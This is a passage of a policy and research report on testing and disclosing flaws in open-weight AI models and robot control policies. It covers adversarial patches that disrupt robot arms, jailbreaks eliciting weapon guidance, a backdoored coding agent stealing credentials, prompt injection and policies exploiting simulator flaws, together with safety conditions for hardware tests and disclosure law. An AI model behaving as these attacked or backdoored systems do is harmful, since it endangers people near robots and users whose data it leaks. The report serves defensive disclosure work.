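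Han and colleagues tested a Franka arm on one task, putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put the patch in view, resumed when they took it away and stopped again when they put it back, which is good evidence that the patch caused it to stop in that run. But they do not give the number of trials, so there is no success rate to report, and they do not describe testing the arm with a harmless patch. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tried their altered instructions on a small SO-100 arm and report that success on the original tasks collapsed.

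These studies show that attacks on VLAs can work outside simulation, but they do not provide a way to predict an attack's success rate on hardware from its rate in simulation. The attack in the 2024 study was much weaker on hardware, while the 2026 patch produced failure rates of 88% and 92% on the arm, compared with 81% in simulation. The two studies used different robots, tasks and patches.

### How well simulation predicts a real robot

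Researchers have studied this question mostly for policies that are not under attack. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments that imitate two common real-robot set-ups. They adjusted the simulated motors until a recorded series of commands moved the gripper along nearly the same path as on the real robot. They also placed real photographs behind the simulated objects and took surface textures from real images. Over about 1,500 trials, simulated and real performance correlated strongly.

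Their main aim was for simulation to rank policies in the same order as real-world performance. They proposed a measure of how badly a simulator gets the order wrong, called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all the policies, so a perfect order scores zero. If two policies really succeed 60% and 50% of the time and the simulator reverses them, the score is 0.10. If the real rates were 90% and 30%, the same mistake would score 0.60.

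In a newer test, Hickok compared five policies on SO-101 Bench, a simulated copy of a real set-up built around the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the physical arm, which would happen by chance one time in 120. With only five policies, though, the 95% interval for the rank violation score still extends up to 0.169.

The simulator was much worse at predicting success rates, overestimating every policy's by 9 to 31 percentage points. A flaw report is usually about whether one policy fails under one condition, and these results give less support for using simulation to test that than to compare policies.

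Close agreement between simulation and reality in one set-up may not carry over to another. Hickok cites a 2026 study that compared five policies over 1,115 real trials and found that SIMPLER's ranking of them agreed only weakly with the ranking from the real trials. Another study found a correlation of 0.90 between simulation and reality when researchers built the scenes and objects carefully, but 0.51 with a default reconstruction.

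Neither Li and colleagues nor Hickok tested attacks, so their results cannot show whether a simulated attack will work on a real robot. The known errors in simulation can also make an attack look either weaker or stronger than it would be on hardware. If a simulator makes a policy look more reliable than it is, the real robot may be easier to disrupt. But a patch pasted perfectly into every image may be more effective than a printed one. There is therefore no good basis for automatically discounting a simulated attack or for assuming that it will work equally well on hardware.

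### Matching the claim to the evidence

A finder can make four increasingly strong claims. In the table, a "restrained" robot is a real arm behind a barrier, with limits on its speed and force.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The policy fails in simulation | Exact versions of the model and simulator, both controls from the same set-up, several seeds and the number of trials | Whether the attack survives a real camera and a real arm |
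| The policy chooses wrong actions on recorded real images | The same recordings with and without the attack, a harmless comparison and the size of the errors | Whether the robot would recover as it moved |
| The policy fails on a restrained robot | An attack delivered through the robot's real camera or instruction channel, with both controls and enough trials | Whether the motion could hurt anyone, and whether other robots behave the same way |
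| The attack causes a hazardous motion | Measured speed, force or entry into a forbidden area, judged against a limit set beforehand, with the safety controller on | How often this would happen in ordinary use |

Recorded images are a useful intermediate step because they contain real lighting and camera noise, and testing with them doesn't require moving a robot arm. But the recording doesn't respond to the policy, whereas on a working robot each action changes the next image. Puthumanaillam and colleagues show mathematically that the robot's final distance from a reference path is at most a weighted sum of its errors along the way. Where errors tend to grow, the earliest ones carry the most weight. A small early error can therefore ruin a task, while a large error on a single recorded image might have little effect if the robot corrected itself on the next step.

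None of the five attack studies establishes the strongest claim in its main results. The 2024 study describes erratic movements on the real arm and plausibly argues that they endanger people, but its hardware figure counts successful attacks without measuring speed or force. A frozen arm and a dangerous swing can both count as task failures, so the finder should describe what the robot did as well as how often it failed.

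The number of trials matters most when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a developer tests a reported attack 20 times on a real arm and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The robot could still fail about one time in seven. Bringing the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate below 5% would take 59 trials without a failure, and bringing it below 1% would take 299. In simulation, 500 successful trials would lower the limit to about 0.6%, but only for the simulated robot. These limits hold only if the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same.

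### Conditions for a hardware test

A hardware test is worth the risk only if the result could change what someone does. It is necessary for a claim that a printed object works in a real room, or that an attack can get past the safety controller. It usually isn't necessary for telling the developer about a well-supported simulated failure, since the developer may have a suitable robot and trained staff. If a hardware test is necessary, these conditions should be in place first:

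- **Permission.** The tester owns the robot or has the owner's written permission. They have also checked whether the maker's disclosure policy limits testing to simulation.
- **An enclosed area.** The barrier covers the arm's full reach, including anything it might hold or throw. The space that the normal task needs is not enough, because an attack may send the arm elsewhere.
- **Limits on speed and force.** The tester sets these in the robot's own safety controller. Limits in the policy's software may fail along with the policy.
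- **An emergency stop.** One person has the stop button within reach, has tested it that day and has no other job during the trial.
- **No bystanders.** Nobody enters to reset the objects until the operator has disabled the arm. This is easy to neglect in a long experiment, and the 2026 study with the ROKAE arm involved 200 trials.
- **Stopping rules.** The tester decides beforehand how many trials to run, what counts as a failure and which events end the session. Any contact with the barrier should end it immediately.

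The tester should also use light, soft objects and remove sharp tools. Mixing attacked and control trials in random order is better than running all the attacks last, when a motor may have warmed up or a camera may have shifted.

Han and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in their 2026 study, describe their robot arms and cameras but not barriers, speed limits or stopping rules, though they may well have used them. Reporting these precautions would help the next tester repeat the work safely.

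ISO 10218 is the relevant international standard for industrial robots. The 2024 study by Wang and colleagues cites its 2011 edition to argue that larger robot movements can increase the hazard. ISO replaced that edition in 2025, so a tester should check the installation against the new one. The conditions above are a sensible minimum for a short experiment, but meeting them does not show that a robot installation complies with the standard.

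A small arm is safer and cheaper to test on. Hickok puts the parts for one SO-101 arm at about $120 to $150, so many finders could test on their own robot. Such a test can show that a printed patch works through a real camera, but not how a heavy industrial arm would behave, because the larger arm may run a different derivative of the policy and will have its own safety controller.

### Weighing a missed hazard against a false alarm

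A developer who dismisses a report because its evidence comes only from simulation may leave a real hazard unfixed. Hickok's simulator overestimated how well every policy performed, and the printed patch in the 2026 study cut success on a real arm by 50 to 60 points. Requiring a hardware demonstration before reading a report would also push finders without a safe laboratory towards unsafe tests.

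False alarms also do harm, because owners may shut down machines that were never at risk and pay less attention to the next warning. The black-box attack that had little more effect than a harmless patch could easily have led to a false alarm. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work on robot navigation in which policies trained in simulation exploited the simulator's imperfections, so the behaviour a tester sees in simulation may depend on a flaw in the simulator.

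How much evidence a finder needs should depend on who receives the claim. A finder can report a failure privately to the developer once it is repeatable in simulation and both controls are in place. A mistaken report would take up some of the developer's staff time, but public weights and a public benchmark make the claim quick to check. The report should label the finding as simulation-only and avoid words such as "dangerous" unless someone has measured a dangerous motion.

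A public warning that asks owners to stop using a robot should normally be based on a physical test. An exception makes sense when the possible injury is severe and the precaution causes little disruption. For example, a deployer could keep people out of a robot arm's reach for a few days while the developer repeats the test on hardware.

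## What the law allows testers and requires of makers

Someone who downloads a model and attacks it on their own computer is limited mainly by the model's licence and the law on harmful content. Terms of use and computer-misuse law also apply to attacks on a hosted model or somebody else's robot, because the tester is using another person's machine.

| Where the test runs | Whose permission the tester needs | Main legal risks |
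|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on the tester's own machine | The developer's, through the licence | Breach of the licence; illegal output |
| A hosted model | The company's, through its terms of use or disclosure policy | A closed account, a lawsuit or a computer-misuse complaint; illegal output |
| The tester's own robot | The software owners', through their licences | Bypassing a software lock; reaching the maker's servers without permission |
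| Someone else's robot | The owner's, preferably in writing | A computer-misuse charge; liability for injury or damage |

Licences differ in what they forbid. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. Meta prohibits some uses of its Llama models and of models derived from them. OpenVLA's code has a permissive licence, but its weights derive from Llama 2, so Meta's conditions apply to them. A tester should therefore read the licences of the parent models too.

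Some outputs are illegal even when a tester runs the model privately. Many countries make it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, including generated ones, and a research purpose may be no defence. In the UK it is an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A tester can often use a milder request to show that a safeguard fails, without producing the worst material.

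A test on a private machine can also reach other people's systems. If a backdoored coding agent sends the credentials it steals to a server, the tester should use fake credentials and a server that belongs to the tester.

### Safe harbour and its gaps

Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith and follow stated rules, usually made in its vulnerability disclosure policy. The company gives up some of its own legal claims. The policy is also evidence that the tester had permission, which matters because computer-misuse offences generally require access without permission. But the promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose servers the test reaches, and it cannot make illegal content legal.

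Many AI companies make no such promise for jailbreaks. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 80% for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to force a wrong answer. These percentages must cover only the vendors that addressed each issue, since 27% of all 264 would be about 71 vendors, more than the 48 that mentioned AI vulnerabilities. A patch that misleads a robot's camera is an adversarial example, so someone who finds one may have a better chance of protection than someone who jailbreaks a chatbot.

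Jailbreak testing often breaches a company's usage policy because the tester has to ask for harmful output. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, warn that safe harbour may not clearly apply when the company also excludes jailbreaks from its security channel. They list Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI among the developers that do so. Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Even if that justifies handling them separately from software bugs, it doesn't justify denying legal protection to people who report them. A company could refuse to pay for jailbreak reports and still promise not to sue the people who submit them.

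A tester can do most of their work on open weights without safe harbour. The lack of it matters when they want to test whether a jailbreak also works on the developer's hosted service. Joining a bounty programme may give them clearer permission for that test, but they often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. It also lets companies sue over some losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose did not exceed his access, because he was entitled to use the database. This makes it harder to treat misuse of an ordinary account as a crime. The Court did not decide whether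 a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits or whether there must be a technical barrier.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers testers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that kind of device or service safer. This definition more clearly covers a tester who makes a hosted agent leak data than one who shows that a chatbot gives biased answers, because bias may not be a "security flaw".

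The policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, so it does not prevent a state prosecution or a company's lawsuit. The Justice Department can change it without Congress, so a tester who relies on it should check the current text in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Register advised against it, finding that obstacles such as account suspensions came from the companies' terms of use, not from section 1201.

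That decision left researchers without a specific exemption for tests that bypass a lock, but it did not make jailbreaking a breach of copyright law. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027. The Librarian did renew an existing exemption for good-faith security research, which can cover software on a device the tester lawfully acquired. That exemption is more useful to someone examining their own robot than to someone probing a hosted chatbot.

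A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise serious cases of intentionally breaking through a security measure to access an information system without permission. Protection for researchers depends on national law, so testers cannot assume it is the same across the EU. Belgium has protected good-faith researchers since 2023 if they meet conditions that include reporting promptly to its national cybersecurity centre.

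### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for connected hardware and software sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. It must report two kinds of event to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A single filing through a shared platform reaches both bodies.

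| Event | First warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actively exploited vulnerability | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available |
| A severe security incident | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

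A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who privately reports a flaw tested on their own robot does not trigger the maker's 24-hour reporting deadline. If the maker then discovers that an attacker has used the flaw, it has to report.

The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats a manufacturer as aware, and starts the reporting period, once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty of exploitation. That may be later than the first email, but the manufacturer should begin the assessment immediately. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. If it is slow to do so, the CSIRT may tell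 them itself.

These duties also cover products already on the market, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and continue after the maker stops supporting them. Makers do not have to search old products for flaws, but they cannot ignore an attack they know about just because the robot is out of date.

Anyone, including an independent tester, may report a vulnerability to a CSIRT or ENISA. The recipient must keep the information confidential, and reporting cannot by itself increase the reporter's liability. This protection is weaker than a safe harbour because the Act expressly allows crimes to be prosecuted. A tester who broke into someone else's robot could still be charged for the break-in.

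#### How the Act covers robots

A robot with a data connection counts as a product with digital elements. In an example from the Commission's draft guidance, an industrial robot sends camera images to a service designed by its maker, and the service calculates where to pick up a part. The service belongs to the product because the robot cannot do the job without it. The same reasoning should apply to a VLA that a maker runs on its own servers to control its robots. By contrast, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance of July 2026, explains that the Act normally excludes software that users only access remotely. A standalone hosted chatbot would therefore usually fall outside it.

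The Act leaves out some machines that other EU rules cover, including medical devices and road vehicles. It also excludes products made exclusively for defence.

From December 2027, manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point that people can reach without using automated tools. They must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless they expect the product to be used for less time. They may not put a product with a known exploitable vulnerability on the market.

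A vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an attacker could use it under practical operating conditions, and according to the draft guidance, some vulnerabilities can be exploited only in a laboratory or simulation. A robot tester's simulation-only result may therefore not show that the robot has an exploitable vulnerability, but the maker would still need a process for investigating the report.

#### Open-source software and bare weights

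Free and open-source software is exempt from the manufacturer's duties if its publisher does not monetise it. To qualify, the software must have openly shared source code and a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it, so a model whose licence prohibits certain uses may not qualify. Orrick also notes that software offered at no charge can count as commercial if it helps its publisher make money from other products or services. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid service would therefore have a weaker claim to the exemption than a university laboratory.

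Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use can count as "stewards", which have lighter duties. They need a security policy and must report active exploitation to the extent that they take part in development, but do not face administrative fines.

It is less clear whether the Act covers bare model weights. It defines software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". The draft guidance takes computer code to mean either machine instructions or source code in a programming language. Weights are numbers and fit neither description, so on a literal reading a file containing only weights is data rather than software. Regulators could argue that weights determine what the finished system does, just as code does. The literal reading seems stronger for weights published alone, but no court has settled the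 question. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue separate guidance on how the Act interacts with the EU's AI Act.

The uncertainty matters less once someone installs the weights in a commercial robot, because the robot is plainly a product and its manufacturer is responsible for the security of the whole robot. Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially also takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part they changed. An integrator that replaces a robot's policy before reselling the robot could take on these duties.

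From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also tell whoever makes or maintains that component. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, says the final guidance lets manufacturers use established coordinated disclosure processes when they share fixes. In principle, the developer of the original policy could then learn of a vulnerability that a robot maker finds.

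Under the draft guidance, a manufacturer need not report a flaw to the original maintainer of an open-source component if it has made its own copy and no longer relies on that maintainer for updates. Many robot makers fine-tune a policy once and then maintain their own version. If regulators treat that version as an independent copy, the original developer may never hear about the flaw.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

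The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights and the required information under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply the documentation. These basic duties do not require providers to accept jailbreak reports from the public.

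Open-weight developers lose the documentation exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. They must then test the model adversarially, reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice describes how developers can carry out their risk-management duties. Following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance.

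The code offers testers a form of safe harbour. Companies that sign this chapter promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who publish findings, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data, public safety and disclosure. The deadline for a company's first report on a serious incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, a finder's private report of a flaw that has harmed nobody would not trigger these deadlines.

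Most current robot policies are probably too small for the systemic-risk rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word pieces) and by six. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version, on which OpenVLA builds, used about 2 trillion tokens:

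6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²²

That is less than 1% of the threshold. OpenVLA's vision components and robot training add to the total but still leave it far below the threshold. A policy that only outputs motor commands may not count as a general-purpose model at all.

If a robot qualifies as a high-risk AI system, its maker can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by showing that the robot complies with the corresponding requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. The maker then doesn't have to prove the same security measures twice.

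### China's rules on vulnerabilities

China adopted its *Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists them as in force. According to the lawyers Duan and Xie, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued the provisions.

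A company in China that provides a network product must report a vulnerability in that product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes the two days as starting with a bug report. Unlike the EU's duty, this one applies even if no attack has taken place. If a researcher privately emails a company about a flaw, the company may therefore have to tell the Chinese government before a fix exists.

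China's regulation requires providers to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days, and Mok's summary, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), also places this duty on providers. Some accounts overstate the duty, such as Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), which claims that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. Article 6 only encourages people and organisations other than providers to report what they find to the provider. Article 5 requires providers to keep a channel open for these reports and keep records of them for at least six months, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

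Article 9 forbids finders in China to publish a vulnerability before the provider offers a remedy, unless they assess the need for early publication with the provider and report to the industry and public security ministries. They also may not publish tools made specifically to exploit a vulnerability, or give undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. A researcher in Beijing who finds a vulnerability in an American model can tell its developer, but sending the same details to CERT/CC in Pittsburgh could break the rule.

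The main worry abroad is that the Chinese state could use these reports to attack other countries. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns in an analysis reported by B2B Cyber Security that state-linked hackers could exploit the information immediately. The council's experts also suspect that the ministry's database has supplied previously unknown vulnerabilities for attacks. The rules clearly give the state early access, but the experts' suspicion is weaker evidence of misuse than a documented case of a reported flaw being used in an attack.

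The regulation covers network products, including hardware and software, so it clearly covers a connected robot. As in Europe, it is less clear whether it covers a file of weights, or whether an ordinary jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability. A finder who reports to Alibaba or Moonshot should consider that the company may pass the report to the state. This matters most for flaws that affect many derivatives, because the state could learn about a weakness before the makers of the affected products do.

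### One robot under three legal systems

Suppose a tester in Belgium buys a Chinese-made robot arm that runs a fine-tuned version of an American open-weight policy. They find that a printed object makes the arm leave its permitted area. The official weights have the same weakness.

Testing the official weights at home mainly raises questions about the licence. The tester can also test their own robot arm, taking the physical precautions any hardware test needs, but owning the arm does not give them permission to probe the maker's servers in China. If the arm sends camera images to those servers, the tester should get the maker's permission or run the policy locally. Belgium's protections may help if the tester meets their conditions, including those on reporting to the authorities, but they would not bind a Chinese prosecutor.

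The robot maker is the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act because it sells the arm in the EU under its own name. The tester's private demonstration does not trigger the 24-hour warning. If an attacker later uses the flaw against a factory, the maker must report once it becomes aware of the attack. A company with no EU establishment files in the member state of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, it files in the member state of its main importer, then its main distributor, and finally wherever it has the most users.

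The American developer has a weaker legal duty, or none. If a university gave away the weights and makes no money from them, the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't impose a manufacturer's duties on it, and the robot policy is unlikely to fall under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. From December 2027 the robot maker may have to tell the developer about the flaw, though it is uncertain how this duty applies to weights and independent copies. Until then, the tester cannot rely on EU law to get the report to the people who could retrain the official model.

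Telling the Chinese maker about a vulnerability probably starts the maker's two-day deadline for reporting it to the ministry. The limits on publication do not normally apply to a tester working in Belgium, but a colleague in China who helped with the research would have to follow them.

The tester could withhold the report from the robot maker to keep it from the Chinese government, but the maker is best placed to update the arms and warn their owners. When people could get hurt, preventing injuries usually matters more than keeping the report from the government. It makes sense to tell the American developer first, or at least on the same day, so that a foreign ministry does not learn about a weakness in the developer's model before the developer does. The tester can also report voluntarily and confidentially to the Belgian CSIRT, so that a European authority gets the information without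 having to wait for an attack.

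## Finding who should receive the report

Once the finder knows where the flaw is and what the law allows, they need someone who will act on the report. Many AI companies publish no contact for security problems, and some of those that do won't accept reports of jailbreaks. When the weights are open, the finder also has more people to tell, because the original developer can't fix the copies that others are running.

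### How many AI companies accept reports

Piao and colleagues took their 264 AI vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for a reporting channel on bug bounty platforms, in web searches and on each company's website, and checked for a security.txt file, which gives a website's security contact. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no channel. Another 40% paid rewards for valid reports, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and the remaining 21 companies gave only an email address or similar contact.

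The table shows how often the 48 policies that mention AI problems (18% of the vendors) accepted each kind of finding. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers.

| Kind of finding | Times mentioned | Times accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
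| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% |

These figures cover so few companies that if one more accepted jailbreaks, the share would rise from 27% to 36%. The pattern is still discouraging for anyone who studies open weights. Companies readily accept reports of model extraction, which hardly matters when the weights are already public, but mostly reject reports of jailbreaks, which anyone can develop on a downloaded copy.

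Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These companies state how they handle AI reports. Eight of them, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays no reward.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** These companies accept security reports but do not mention AI. They may still act on an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched prompt injection flaws although its policy does not mention them.
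- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** This label makes the group sound more hostile than it is, since 96 of these companies simply had no channel. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports.

Companies that develop models did better than the rest. Only 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can therefore usually reach the original developer, but may struggle to reach companies further down the supply chain. Gartner's lists do not include hobbyists who publish derivatives.

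### Where a jailbreak report can go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A finder has to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before submitting a jailbreak.

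OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, but ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that the program excludes jailbreaks. The program covers problems such as prompt injection that steals data, if the attack works at least half the time. The problem must be in an active OpenAI product, so a flaw in someone's downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b may not qualify.

In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, companies' most common reasons for excluding jailbreaks and similar findings were that the report showed no measurable security impact and that the model was behaving as expected. Meta excluded problems that testers could not reproduce consistently. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

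Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that repairs need long-term work, pointing out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. They also tried the two in-product reporting options that Google relies on instead of a disclosure programme. Neither option let them describe a jailbreak method or came with a promise that Google would act.

Their answer is convincing for a hosted model, where the company can add a defence for every user at once. It is weaker for open weights, because a new filter protects only the deployers who install it. But the objection that a jailbreak affects only one session is weak in both cases, because a model that gives someone usable instructions for a weapon puts people outside the session at risk.

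SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, tells finders to email model problems to its safety team. Barton-Cooper emailed the team in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. The company may have acted without telling him, and we can't tell from one report how it handles others. But a finder with evidence this serious needs to know whether anyone has read it.

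Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. The motive is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it influenced SpaceXAI.

#### What the non-disclosure agreements forbid

Anthropic's agreement for its weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that companies need some protection against early publication, but these agreements have no end date. They also leave unclear whether a finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

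This is a particular problem for open weights. A finder who signs such an agreement with the original developer could lose the right to warn the makers of derivatives, who need to repair their own versions. The finder should read the agreement before deciding whether the reward is worth it.

Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, shows that an NDA isn't essential. Anyone can take part. Participants can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of harm, but its terms would suit an open-weight developer well.

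#### Developers and hosts of open weights

A company can welcome AI security reports and still reject jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues place Meta among the nine most supportive vendors, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave list it among those that exclude jailbreaks. A finder should therefore check whether the policy covers the specific type of flaw, and not rely on the company's reputation.

Hugging Face, also among the nine, states in its policy that its list of vulnerability types is not exhaustive, so a finder with an unusual case has a reason to write. Moonshot is a less encouraging example because it did not reply to Mindgard about the jailbreak Mindgard found in Kimi 2.6.

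Vendors' policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes across 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, so the finder should read the vendor's current policy on the day they report.

### A jailbreak that CERT/CC coordinated

A coordinator can help when a jailbreak affects several companies or when a developer has no suitable channel for reports. For example, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) describes two jailbreaks, each reported by a different finder, that worked on many chatbots with almost no change. The first affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Meta AI, and the second affected seven of the eight.

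CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, so the five companies had 50 days to respond, Meta had 38 and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services, but Microsoft is missing from the list of notified companies. A finder who uses a coordinator should ask which companies it has contacted and when.

DeepSeek is the only company with a statement in the company-by-company list. The statement is dated three weeks after CERT/CC notified the company. DeepSeek considered the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The list marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same note names it among the affected services. The discrepancy probably reflects a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

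The other six companies have no statement in the list. They may still have acted, since CERT/CC also writes that various vendors changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. OpenAI had responded to CERT/CC about an earlier jailbreak, and Cullen's vulnerability note on it includes a statement in which the company thanked the finder.

The case shows that a coordinator will handle a jailbreak and can contact competing companies under a shared publication date. It is weaker evidence about open weights because, although DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral also publish model weights, the repairs in the note were changes to hosted services.

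### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to save finders from writing a separate report for every company. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) had already called for a standard report and a central body to pass it on. They argued that researchers often told one developer about a flaw and left other affected companies unaware.

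To design the system, Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing ones run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight of the organisations shared reports with others. The team then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Finders wanted a short form, but recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem.

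The resulting form has eight steps, which work broadly as follows:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities.
2. The finder identifies the affected system and can add contact details.
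3. The finder selects the kinds of harm and describes the flaw. The form shows only the questions that fit the earlier answers.
4. The finder can add evidence, instructions for reproducing the flaw and plans for publication.
5. FLARE-AI produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the system and the type of flaw.
6. The finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it.

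The full form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the version launched on 1 July as a demonstration that routed reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it gave the finder a list of recipients and a file to send. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still considered the project early-stage and dependent on whether the laboratories chose to take part.

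FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage its cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists review reports from FLARE-AI and contact affected companies if a report warrants it. A finder should still wait for each recipient to acknowledge the report before assuming it has arrived.

FLARE-AI can already save a finder some typing, but someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model still has to work out who needs the report. Longpre and colleagues left the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work, so naming the original model will not necessarily bring up the people who maintain its derivatives. None of the seven AI developers they consulted was Chinese, although Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models.

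### An order of contact for open weights

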